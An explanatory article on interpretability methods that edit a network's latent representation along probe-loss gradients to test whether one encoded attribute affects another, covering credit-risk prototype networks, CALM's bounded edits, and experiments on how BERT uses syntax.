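# Measuring how a change in one learned attribute affects a neural network's belief in another, using gradient edits of its latent representation

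## Background: attributes inside a network, and why reading them is not enough

A neural network usually carries information about more than it outputs. A network trained to judge loan applications converts each application into a list of numbers before it produces a verdict. That list can reveal the applicant's age as well as the risk of default, even when the application doesn't state an age. We can then ask whether the network's belief about an applicant's credit risk would change if it came to believe the applicant was older.

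In *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness*, Tucker and Shah (2022) trained small networks on the German credit dataset, a common test case in fairness research, to predict both credit risk and whether the applicant was over 25. A lender may not want age to affect the credit prediction. Deleting the age column is a weak remedy because the other columns usually contain information about age, so checking whether age matters requires looking inside the network.

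### From a record to a belief

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps, called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the results and passes on a new list of numbers. The list at some inner layer is the latent representation, or embedding, of the input, written z. In Tucker and Shah's credit networks, z had 32 numbers, and no single one has to mean anything on its own. An attribute such as age more often corresponds to a combination of them that is high for older applicants and low for younger ones. If each applicant is a point in a 32-dimensional space, that combination is a direction in it.

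A readout is any function that turns z into a prediction about an attribute. The simplest kind multiplies each number in z by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, giving a score s = w·z + b for each value the attribute can take. Scores can be any size, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. With two values, "over 25" and "not over 25", the probability of "over 25" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score for "over 25" minus the score for "not over 25".

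Tucker and Shah's readouts instead give each value of an attribute a prototype, which is a learned point in the same space as z. The score is minus the squared distance from z to the prototype, so nearer prototypes receive more probability. With two prototypes, p₁ and p₂, the readout is linear, because the squared terms in z cancel and the difference in scores is 2z·(p₁ − p₂) plus a constant. Only movement parallel to the line joining the two prototypes changes the prediction.

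The probability that a readout assigns to a value is what "belief" means here. The word implies nothing about mental states.

Changes in belief are easier to compare in log-odds than in probabilities. The log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), equal the score difference d, so for a linear readout a given step in z always changes them by the same amount. The same step changes the probability more for an applicant whose probability starts near 0.5 than for one whose probability starts near 0 or 1. For example, raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising them from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98.

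### What the gradient of a loss tells us

A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction is from a chosen label. For probabilities, it is usually minus the logarithm of the belief in that label, so it is 0.11 if the belief is 0.9 and 1.61 if the belief is 0.2. A gradient lists the rate at which the loss would change if each number in some set increased slightly. In ordinary training, those numbers are the network's weights. The training program computes the gradient, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

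The same calculus works if one holds every weight fixed and changes z instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to z has one entry for each number in z, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. A step in the opposite direction makes the readout more confident in the label, even if the label is false. For an applicant aged 23, for example, one can compute the age loss against the label "over 25" and step against the gradient, which moves z towards the region where the readout gives "over 25".

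For a linear readout with two values, the gradient is −(1 − p)w, where p is the current belief in the chosen label and w is the readout's direction for that label. The downhill step therefore always runs along w and shrinks as p approaches 1. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used gradients of this sort on language models to make "counterfactual embeddings", edited vectors that represent what z would have been if the attribute had been different.

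### What an accurate probe shows

Most credit models have no output for age. To measure such a model's belief about age, a researcher freezes the network, collects z for many applicants of known age, and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict age from z. The usual probe is a linear map followed by softmax, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), because a more complex probe might compute age itself instead of finding it already computed in z.

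High accuracy then shows that z contains information about age, but not that the network relies on it. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the network and the probe are trained separately, and that the probe's score does not depend on the network's output. The probe would do just as well if the later layers ignored age entirely.

Probes can detect attributes that don't help with a network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task because it never varied. A probe for tense still reached 82.8% accuracy on one of these networks, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came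 from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training. In an artificial task, the researchers also inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. Probes detected it well above chance, although it had no bearing on the answer.

Probes for age have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that linear probes on the language model Llama-2-Chat-13B could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98% accuracy, and took this as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares those figures with the accuracy of a classifier that used only which words and letter sequences occurred in the conversation, without access to the model. It scored 92 to 98%. The model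 may still represent its user, but the probe accuracies can't show that it does.

A probe may also find a direction that the network does not use, even when the network does use the attribute. This problem matters more for anyone who wants to edit z. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted two linear probes for the birth year of named people in the language model Llama-2-7B. One used ordinary least squares, the textbook way of fitting a line, and the other used ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. Least squares fitted the data better, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25. The researchers then replaced the value along the probe's direction in one person's z with another person's value, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to match. The error was 13.7 with the least-squares direction, the same as with no swap, and 7.1 with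 the ridge direction.

This happens because least squares sets the weight along each independent direction of variation in z to that direction's covariance with birth year divided by its variance. A direction that hardly varies can therefore get a very large weight from a small accidental covariance. Testing the probes on new people would have revealed the problem here, since the least-squares error rose to 0.38 while the ridge error stayed at 0.28. But this test is not reliable. In a small network trained on artificial sequences, the least-squares probe predicted better on new data too, yet swaps along its direction still had almost no effect.

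The size of the gap varies from case to case. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the inner vector of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of component features and ranked them twice, by their weight in a probe for truthfulness and by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. The top hundred features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers. Deleting 16 that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and deleting 16 random ones flipped 1%. The features the probe weighted heavily therefore did affect the answers, but much of what the probe picked up had little to do with them.

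Moving z along a probe's direction does sometimes change a model's output. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes for age and other traits on three language models, then moved z along the probes' weights and found that this countered assumptions the models had drawn from stereotyped foods and hobbies. An attribute that a probe reads poorly may still affect the output. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports middle-layer patches from which the count was barely readable, yet swapping them could flip the model's answer. Probe accuracy alone could not have shown either result, so both studies had to change z.

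### Observing and intervening

Suppose that, across a thousand applicants, the model's belief in default is low wherever its belief in "over 25" is high. Several arrangements inside the network would produce this observed pattern. The model might work out risk partly from age, or both beliefs might depend on a third attribute, such as years in a job, with neither depending on the other. To tell these apart, we have to intervene by setting one belief and measuring the other. In statistical notation, the average output given c = 1 describes the cases where c happens to be 1, while the average output given do(c = 1) describes what happens when someone sets c to 1.

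Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the example of a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. A model trained on it responds only to colour. Across the dataset, its output correlates with whether the animal is a cat, but turning a white dog into a white cat would not change the output.

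An intervention on age could target the applicant, the model's input or its latent representation z. We cannot make an applicant older. We can change the age field on the form, but the other fields would still contain evidence of the original age, and many models have no age field. Editing z avoids both problems, but it only measures how the model's beliefs are related, not whether older people repay their loans.

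Intervening on z can also change attributes other than the one we meant to change. Since most cats in the data are white, a direction fitted to separate cats from dogs will lie close to the direction for white. Moving z along the "cat" direction therefore also moves it towards "white", which changes the output even though the model does not use species.

### Correlation, overlap and use

People easily confuse correlation, overlap and use, but each can occur without the others. Two attributes are correlated if they vary together in the training data, as when older applicants default less often. They overlap if their directions in z are not perpendicular, so that a step along the direction for age is partly a step along the direction for credit risk. The network uses one attribute to determine another if, for example, it computes credit risk partly from age.

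The correlation between two attributes in the data does not determine how much a network's representations of them overlap. Tucker and Shah built an artificial world in which every rainy day was cold and every sunny day was hot, and trained networks to predict both attributes. Despite the perfect correlation, the networks learned arbitrary relationships between the two without further constraints. In the credit networks, the researchers could add a training penalty that drove the directions for age and risk to be perpendicular, without changing the records. Correlation also does not show what causes what. Rain might cause the cold, or atmospheric pressure might cause both, and the data would look the same.

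Overlap is common in large models. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) derives directions for personal qualities such as adaptability and collaboration from a language model and finds that most of them are far more similar than perpendicular directions would be. Steering the model along either the adaptability or the collaboration direction significantly changed how likely it was to hire a candidate. But if directions are similar, steering along one also steers along the others, so we cannot tell from the change in hiring alone which quality the decision depends on.

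A model can use an input that has no correlation with its output. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose inputs are independent coin flips and whose output records whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one flip doesn't help predict the output, but changing any one flip always changes it.

In Tucker and Shah's networks, the readouts for age and risk both take z directly as input, and neither feeds into the other. If an edit aimed at age changes the belief about risk, the change is due entirely to overlap between how z represents the two attributes. When an edit is made in the middle of a language model, later layers compute with the edited vector, so a change in the output may also reflect the model's use of the edited attribute.

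### The method in four steps

Age is the target attribute in the running example, the one whose loss drives the edit. Credit risk is the observed attribute.

1. **Encode.** Run the applicant's record through the network as far as the chosen layer, keep z, and note the belief each readout gives.
2. **Edit.** Compute the gradient of the age loss with respect to z and move z along it, with all weights fixed, in the direction that raises the belief in "over 25". Call the result z'.
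3. **Read both beliefs again.** Apply the same two readouts to z'.
4. **Compare the changes.** Set the change in the belief about credit risk against the change in the belief about age, which Tucker and Shah do by dividing one by the other to get a number they call ρ.

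## Changing an encoded attribute by following a loss gradient

The four steps do not specify details such as which layer to edit, how far to move at each gradient update and when to stop. Tucker and colleagues worked out a full procedure for language models in 2021. It suits any network that you can split at some layer k into a lower part that turns an input s into z and an upper part that turns z into the output.

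```
Given: a network, a layer k, an input s, a readout f with loss L,
       the desired attribute value c, and a step size η

1  lower ← layers 1 to k;  upper ← the remaining layers
2  train f to predict the attribute from z, with the network fixed
3  z  ← lower(s)
4  z' ← z
5  repeat
6      g  ← gradient of L(f(z'), c) with respect to z'
7      z' ← z' − η·g
8  until the stopping rule is met
9  compare f(z') with f(z), and upper(z') with upper(z)
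```

Line 2 needs many labelled inputs, but the lines after it use only one input. The loop changes only z'. Tucker and Shah's credit networks don't need line 2, because they already contain a classifier for age, and their upper part is the classifier for credit risk.

### One step by hand

Suppose z has only two numbers, and the readout for "over 25" computes the log-odds d = 3z₁ + 4z₂. An applicant has z = (0.2, −0.4), so d = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The belief in "over 25" is then 0.27, and the loss against that label is −log 0.27 = 1.31.

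The gradient is −(1 − 0.27) × (3, 4) = (−2.19, −2.92). With a step size of 0.1, subtracting it gives z' = (0.2 + 0.219, −0.4 + 0.292) = (0.419, −0.108). The log-odds rise to 0.83 and the belief to 0.70. Two more passes through the loop give the last two rows below.

| Step | z' | Log-odds | Belief in "over 25" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.200, −0.400) | −1.00 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 1 | (0.419, −0.108) | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
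| 2 | (0.511, 0.014) | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 3 | (0.562, 0.082) | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Each step raises the log-odds by η(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights, which is 25 here. The first step adds 0.1 × 0.73 × 25 = 1.83, and later steps add less.

### Step size and stopping

Tucker and colleagues replaced the plain step in line 7 with the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam divides a running average of each number's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so each number in z' usually moves by no more than about 0.0001 per update, however steep the loss is. Adam also changes the direction of the edit. In the example above, the two gradients are always in the ratio 3 to 4, but Adam's division cancels this difference and moves both numbers by the same amount.

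The 2021 experiments ended each edit after 5,000 updates in a row without an improvement in the loss. In brief trials, values of this limit, called the patience, from 50 to 5,000 gave similar results. An edit could also end when z' reaches a local minimum of the loss or when the loss falls below a threshold, but the patience rule avoids having to choose a threshold for each task. One edit took less than a minute on a desktop graphics card.

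The patience rule suited those experiments because most of the probes predicted how far apart two words are in a sentence's parse tree, the diagram of its grammatical structure. The loss for such a probe can reach zero, when the predicted distances match the desired tree. A logistic readout's loss instead keeps falling by smaller and smaller amounts as z' moves further out, so a patience rule would end the edit only when the improvements became smaller than the computer's numerical precision. It makes more sense to stop that kind of edit when the belief reaches a chosen value, such as 0.9.

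### Which loss to follow

The loss can also come from the language model's own output layer instead of a probe. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to avoid the mismatch between what a probe picks up and what the model uses. In a sentence such as "The key … on the table", the method raises the model's score for "are" and lowers its score for "is". At the last layer, the gradient is the output weights for "are" minus those for "is", so it takes almost no computation.

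Editing the representation until the model scores "are" above "is" avoids the mismatch, but it can't test whether the model uses grammatical number to choose the verb. The edit changes the verb regardless of what made the model score "is" higher. If the loss comes from a probe for number instead, the verb may or may not change, so the experiment can test whether the model uses number.

### Where the method came from

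Researchers were editing networks through probes before 2021. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) worked with an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries two vectors forward, a hidden activation and a memory cell. English verbs in the present tense agree with their subjects, so the network has to keep track of whether the subject was singular or plural until it reaches the verb, often with nouns of the opposite number in between. Probes showed that when the LSTM preferred the wrong verb form, it had often encoded the subject's number poorly from the subject onwards.

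The researchers therefore intervened at the subject. They trained four probes to predict grammatical number, one for each of the two vectors in each of the LSTM's two layers. They paused the LSTM after it had processed the subject and compared the probes' predictions with the correct number. They then moved the vectors along the gradient of the error, with a step size of 0.5, and resumed processing. The share of sentences in which the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences. On nonsense versions of the same sentences, made with random words of the right grammatical type, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%.

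The test set has 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so the first gain is three sentences (from 32 to 35) and the second is 18 (from 261 to 279 out of 369). Most of the evidence therefore comes from the nonsense sentences. The edit also appears fairly precise. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unedited network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the edit, "suggests" was ahead by 0.75 in log-probability, while the scores for the words between the subject and the verb changed by less than 0.03.

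The higher accuracy indicates that the LSTM uses the information the probes found. If the probes had picked up some accidental pattern in the vectors, moving the vectors along it should not have helped the network choose a verb several words later. The higher accuracy doesn't mean that the LSTM became better at grammar, because the researchers supplied the right answer through the edit.

A second precursor, from computer security, is *Adversarial examples for generative models* by Kos, Fischer and Song (2017). They attacked networks that compress an image into a short vector z and then reconstruct the image from it. In their scenario, a sender transmits only z, and an attacker gives the sender an image that looks like a kitten but that the receiver's network reconstructs as a request for money. In one version of the attack, they froze the network, trained a classifier on z and followed the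 gradient of the classifier's loss. They used this gradient to change the image's pixels, so z changed only indirectly.

Khorasani and colleagues cite Plug and Play Language Models, a 2019 method that uses gradients to control what a language model writes. It updates the model's internal vectors with the gradient of a separate classifier, for example to change the text's topic. A penalty keeps the altered model's word probabilities close to the original ones.

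In 2021, Tucker and colleagues turned the edit into a general test of what information a network uses. Giulianelli's group had used simple probes to correct a binary attribute towards its true value. Tucker's procedure works with any differentiable readout, including multi-layer probes, and can target any value, including an entire parse tree. It also replaces one value of an attribute with another, whereas the closest earlier method, amnesic probing, suppressed the attribute. Suppression can show whether a model needs syntax, and swapping one parse for another can also show whether the model's output changes as grammar predicts. The output did so in some BERT experiments but not in others.

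*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) proposes a linear alternative to gradient edits, which it calls "expressive and powerful, but less controllable". The linear method guarantees that every linear classifier trained on the original vectors will assign the edited vector to the chosen class, whereas a gradient edit guarantees nothing about any readout except the one whose loss it follows.

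### Keeping the edit inside a box

The 2021 procedure does not limit how far z' can move from z. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, regard this as its main weakness. They describe the procedure as an unconstrained attack on the probe, which runs until the probe's loss stops improving, however much z has changed. They argue that such an edit may do "indiscriminate damage" to whatever else z encodes. Their own framework, CALM, lets each number in z change by at most ε, so the edited vector stays inside a box centred on z with sides of length 2ε.

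CALM borrows two ways of moving inside the box from research on attacks. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step:

z' = z − ε · sign(g)

Here g is the gradient of the loss measured against the desired value, and sign replaces each entry of g with +1 or −1, so every number moves by ε in the direction that lowers the loss. The published formula has a plus sign, which would raise this loss, but the accompanying text describes lowering it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller sign steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. If a step moves a number outside the box, PGD moves it back to the nearest edge.

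In the two-number example, with ε = 0.1, FGSM moves z from (0.2, −0.4) to (0.3, −0.3). The log-odds rise from −1 to −0.3 and the belief from 0.27 to 0.43. This is the highest belief in the box, so no edit within this radius can make the readout favour "over 25". PGD ends at the same corner, because the signs of a linear readout's gradient never change. The two methods can differ only when the readout is nonlinear, since the gradient's signs may then differ between z and other points in the box.

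Davies and colleagues used nonlinear probes with two hidden layers. They tried radii of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 and chose 0.1. At 0.3, even random changes to z considerably damaged the model's predictions. Below 0.1, the edits changed the predictions for only a few test items. Their PGD runs took 40 steps of size 0.01, but their main results use FGSM.

The test with random changes supports the claim that large edits do damage, but it doesn't directly measure what the 2021 edits did. A box also gives fairly loose protection, because it limits each number separately. If all 768 numbers in one of BERT's vectors move by 0.1, the vector moves by 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8. The box also doesn't distinguish directions that encode other attributes from directions that encode nothing. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical limit on the collateral damage from their edits, and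 they recommend checking for it by experiment.

### Scoring a model against a known causal structure

CALM uses these edits to test whether a model relies on the right attributes to perform a task. The researcher first writes down which attributes should determine the answer, then edits each attribute in turn and checks whether the model's predictions change when, and only when, they should.

Davies and colleagues applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that fill in missing words. Each of their 14 tasks concerns one relation between words, such as "is a", "part of" or "used for". One prompt reads "A laser is a … which creates coherent light", and the right answer is "device". In the "is a" task, erasing the model's representation of the "is a" relation should change its answers, but erasing any of the other 13 relations should not.

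The researchers made their edits at the last layer, in the vector for the missing word. The models compute their answer from this vector alone, so no later layer could recover the erased relation from somewhere else. For each of the 14 edits, they then measured the overlap o, the share of the model's top predictions that survived. The score for a task is

score = (1/14) × [(1 − o for the task's own relation) + the sum of o for the other 13 relations]

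They averaged this over prompts, over lists of the top one to ten predictions, and over ten separately trained sets of probes.

A perfect model would score 1. Davies and colleagues' baseline, a model whose predictions change completely after every edit, scores 1/14, or about 0.07. BERT averaged 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334. (Davies and colleagues list RoBERTa and 0.381 first when reporting these averages, but they also write that RoBERTa scored lower, so 0.381 must be BERT's.) Both models beat the baseline on every task, and BERT scored higher than RoBERTa on 12 of the 14. Their average accuracy was almost identical, at 0.3099 for BERT and 0.3094 for RoBERTa. Across the tasks, the gap between the two models' scores tended to rise with the gap in their accuracy (rank correlation 0.51), but the correlation was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.064).

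Davies and colleagues conclude that both models rely more on the right relation than on irrelevant ones. The averages don't establish this, because the baseline is too easy to beat. A model whose predictions never changed after any edit would fail only the first of the 14 checks and score 13/14, or 0.93, without using any of the relations. If a model keeps the same share o of its predictions after every edit, its score is (1 + 12o)/14. A model that kept 36% of its predictions whichever relation was erased would therefore match BERT's score of 0.381 without distinguishing between the relations.

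The score also depends on ε. A smaller box changes fewer predictions, which pushes the score of any model towards 0.93. Evidence that BERT relies on the right relation would require comparing the two kinds of overlap directly, to see whether its predictions change more when that relation is erased than when another one is.

The assumption that the other 13 relations are irrelevant is also a simplification. Davies and colleagues note that knowing a tree is made of bark helps predict whether it is a plant.

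### Edits and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, changed so slightly that people hardly notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Attackers usually find the change by holding the classifier's weights fixed and following the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels. A gradient edit is the same calculation with z in place of the pixels. FGSM and PGD were both designed as attacks. One objection to the whole method is therefore that the edit may exploit some quirk of the readout, changing the value it outputs for the attribute although z encodes much the same thing as before.

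The attack by Kos and colleagues shows that a gradient edit to a latent vector z can change a classifier's answer without making the same change in the image reconstructed from z. On images of handwritten digits, their classifier identified the right digit from z 98% of the time. After the attack, it always gave the wrong digit the attackers had chosen. Yet the network that reconstructs images from z often didn't produce that digit. When the target was 4, most of the reconstructions looked like a 5. The researchers attributed this to the classifier, which sometimes gave confident answers for vectors unlike any in its training data. When they instead moved z toward the average z of real images of a zero, almost every reconstruction was a zero.

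Tucker and colleagues replied to this objection in their 2021 paper. Attacks on images try to make a classifier answer incorrectly, whereas their edits move between valid readings of an ambiguous sentence. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", either the girl or the boy may have the telescope, and the edit moves z towards one of these parses. They also looked for edits that changed both the probe's output and the language model's. If only the probe's output changed, they would still have learned that the probe and the model rely on different features.

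The second part of this reply is stronger. An ambiguous sentence ensures that the desired parse is a possible reading, but not that z' resembles any vector the model would produce for that reading. A change in the output is harder to explain away, provided the parse predicts that change. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling", one parse requires "was" and the other "were". If an edit merely exploited a quirk of the probe, we would have no particular reason to expect it to raise the probability of "were" when the target is the plural parse. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may not use syntax, or the edit may have changed the probe's output without changing the parse the model encodes.

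The argument from ambiguity doesn't apply to the loan applicants, because a 23-year-old is clearly not over 25. The edit therefore pushes z towards a false label, as an attack would. But Tucker and Shah read age with the network's own classifier, so there is no separate probe to fool. The remaining risk is that z' is unlike the representation of any real applicant, which would make the network's belief about credit risk poor evidence of how it treats real applicants.

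When the readout is a probe, a second probe trained on different data is a more direct check because it is less likely to share the first one's quirks. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used such probes in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* to measure an edit's completeness (how fully it changes the target attribute) and selectivity (how little it changes other attributes).

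## The syntax experiments on BERT, and what redundant encoding hid

In 2021, Tucker and colleagues used gradient edits to test whether BERT relies on the grammatical structure of a sentence when it fills in a missing word. Probes had already shown that BERT's vectors encode this structure, but not that BERT uses it. The edits changed the output of one version of BERT in the way expected from the grammar, but had no consistent effect on another. A year later, an overlapping group of researchers found that the lack of a consistent effect was mostly a fault of the probes.

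### One sentence, two trees

The missing word in "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling" depends on how one reads the rest. If the woman saw that both the boy and the dog were falling, the word is "were". If she saw the boy, and the dog was falling, the word is "was".

Each reading has its own parse tree. In the trees used here, the main verb is at the top and every other word hangs from the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, and a word's depth is its distance from the top. Under the usual conventions, the "were" tree runs from "saw" down to "falling", then "boy", then "dog". In the "was" tree, "boy" and "falling" both hang from "saw", and "dog" hangs from "falling".

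| | "were" tree | "was" tree |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from "boy" to "dog" | 1 | 3 |
| Distance from "boy" to "falling" | 1 | 2 |
| Distance from "dog" to "falling" | 2 | 1 |
| Depth of "boy" | 2 | 1 |
| Depth of "dog" | 3 | 2 |
| Depth of "falling" | 1 | 1 |

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had designed probes for both quantities in 2019. Their distance probe takes the vectors of two words, u and v, multiplies the difference between them by a matrix B, and predicts the squared length of the result:

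predicted distance = ‖B(z_u − z_v)‖²

Training adjusts B until these predictions match the distances in hand-made parse trees. The depth probe does the same with a single word's vector. For an edit towards the "were" reading, the loss is the gap between the predicted distances and those in the "were" tree.

Tucker and colleagues trained both probes on each of BERT's 25 layers, using 5,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text. They also built two- and three-layer distance probes, which can detect nonlinear patterns.

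### The sentences and the test

The experiments used four sets of ambiguous sentences, most of them generated by filling the slots of a template with different words.

| Set | Sentences | Example | What the parse decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 243 | The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling. | "were" or "was" |
| NP/Z | 60 | When the dog scratched the vet … ran. | an adverb ("immediately") or a new subject ("she") |
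| Relative clause | 192 | The tall men and poor women who were corrupt paid the politician. Who was corrupt? | both groups or only the women |
| NP/VP | 144 | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | the girl or the boy |

The researchers ran the first two sets through the ordinary BERT model, which predicts masked words. For the coordination sentences, they added up the probabilities the model gave to five candidate words and recorded the plural forms' share of that total. They ran the other two sets through a BERT model further trained on question answering. This model answers by selecting a span of the text, so they recorded the probability that the answer began in the first noun phrase.

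The researchers compared BERT's outputs for the same sentence, either before and after an edit or after edits towards each of its two parses. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the edits have no effect, increases and decreases should be about equally common and equally large, so this sum should be close to half the total of all the ranks. The researchers called an effect significant if the probability of getting a sum at least as high as the observed one, assuming no effect, was below 0.01.

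The 243 coordination sentences also violate the test's assumption of independence, because they are all the combinations of 15 words in one template. A significant result therefore shows that an edit works reliably on this template, but not that it works on English sentences in general.

### Distance worked, depth did not

Edits through the distance probes shifted BERT's predictions for the masked word towards words that fit the chosen parse, and the multi-layer probes had more effect than the linear one. With the three-layer probe, editing towards the plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural words at layers including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, plural words were significantly more likely after edits towards the plural parse than after edits towards the singular parse. The results were similar for the NP/Z sentences. Editing towards the adverb parse made adverbs significantly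 more likely than editing towards the rival parse at layers 5 to 19, and significantly more likely than no edit at layers 4 to 13.

The effect fades in the last layers, probably because BERT computes its prediction from the vector at the gap, and a late edit leaves few layers in which changes to the other words' vectors can affect that vector.

The depth probes produced no consistent change, even with extra layers. Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT uses a representation of syntax based on distances. They also pointed out that the success of the multi-layer probes counts against the common advice to keep probes simple.

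On the question-answering model, no probe had a consistent effect. The answer depended more on which layer the researchers edited than on which parse they edited towards. The probes seemed to work, since they accurately decoded syntax from this model and recovered the intended trees from the edited vectors. The researchers took this as a sign that the model might not use the syntactic information the probes detected, but admitted they couldn't prove it. They found this plausible because earlier work had shown that training BERT on a specific task makes its representations less like those of humans.

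### How an accurate probe can edit the wrong copy

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, offered another explanation. Suppose z contains two identical copies of the information about syntax, and the probe reads one while the network reads the other.

Suppose a single number s represents the parse, with s = +1 for the "were" tree and s = −1 for the "was" tree. The network stores it twice, so z = (s, s), but its later layers use only the first copy and compute the log-odds of "were" as 2z₁. A probe trained to detect the parse happens to use only the second copy and computes the log-odds of the plural parse as 2z₂. For every real sentence z₁ equals z₂, so the probe is as accurate as possible, and no test on real sentences can reveal that it uses a different copy from the one the later layers use.

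Suppose the researcher edits a sentence that starts with the "was" reading, z = (−1, −1), where the probe's belief in the plural parse and the network's probability for "were" are both 0.12. The probe's loss doesn't depend on z₁, so its gradient with respect to z₁ is zero and the edit changes only z₂. Moving to z' = (−1, 1) raises the probe's belief to 0.88 but leaves the network's probability for "were" at 0.12. The researcher would conclude that the network doesn't use syntax, even though syntax alone determines its output in this example.

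A second probe, which computes the log-odds as z₁ + z₂, makes the same predictions on real sentences. Its gradient has equal entries for both copies, so an edit that raises its belief to 0.88 ends at (1, 1) and also brings the network's probability for "were" to 0.88. The two probes therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the network.

A similar failure can occur when the network reads both copies and either one is enough to produce the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination and argues that removing one component at a time will systematically miss such causes, because the remaining copy keeps the output the same. An edit that changes every copy avoids both problems.

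### Does BERT store syntax more than once?

To test whether real networks store syntax redundantly, Tucker and colleagues measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimated the mutual information between the 768 numbers that represent a word at layer 4 and the word's depth in the parse tree, then repeated the estimate with only the first 384 numbers and with only the last 384.

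| Model | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

(The inference model judges whether one sentence follows from another.)

If the two halves had no information in common, the whole vector would contain at least as much as both halves added together, which is 4.8 nats for the masked-word model. The estimate for the whole was 2.7 nats, barely more than for the second half alone. The estimation method gives lower bounds, so the true figure could be higher, but it can't plausibly reach 4.8 nats because that would require sentences with more than 120 different depths (e^4.8 ≈ 122).

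Most of the depth information in these vectors is therefore available in more than one place. A probe could read it from any of these places, but the table doesn't show whether the probe uses the same ones as the network. The table also covers only depth, not distance.

### Training probes with some of the input missing

To make the probe read every copy, the researchers put a dropout layer in front of it, which sets a share α of the input numbers to zero, chosen at random for each training batch. A probe that relies on one copy fails whenever that copy is missing, so training favours probes that spread their weight over all of them. The researchers switched dropout off when they made the edits.

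For a linear probe with a squared-error loss, we can calculate this pressure exactly. Dropout normally scales the surviving inputs up by 1/(1 − α) to keep their average the same. On average, it then adds this amount to the loss:

α/(1 − α) × (w₁²z₁² + w₂²z₂²)

With α = 0.4 and the example's values of z₁² = z₂² = 1, the added term is 0.67 × 4 = 2.67 for the probe with weights (0, 2) and 0.67 × 2 = 1.33 for the probe with weights (1, 1). For a given sum of weights, the term is smallest when the weights are equal. It is a form of the ridge penalty that gave the better direction for editing birth years in Llama-2. The BERT probes had three layers and were nonlinear, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but the effect is in the same direction.

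The 2022 experiments used a smaller BERT than the 2021 experiments, so the researchers tested ordinary probes alongside the dropout probes. They trained each kind five times from different random starting weights. They also replaced the patience rule with a target for the probe's loss and found that edits with a lower target usually had larger effects.

As in 2021, ordinary distance probes had an effect on the masked-word model, while ordinary depth probes had little or none. With α = 0.4, both kinds had much larger effects. The earlier finding that BERT responds to distance but not depth was therefore a false negative for depth.

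The question-answering model changed even more. On inputs such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", edits at layer 2 towards different parses shifted the model's probabilities by at most 2% with an ordinary distance probe and by about 20% with α = 0.5. The effects were smaller for relative clauses and for telescope-type sentences. With depth probes, every positive dropout rate still gave a larger effect than no dropout in all three sets of sentences.

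Besides adding dropout, the researchers trained the new probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. Even without dropout, the distance probes now had a small effect on this model, which shrank when the researchers went back to 30 passes. The 2021 null result may therefore have come partly from stopping the probes' training too early.

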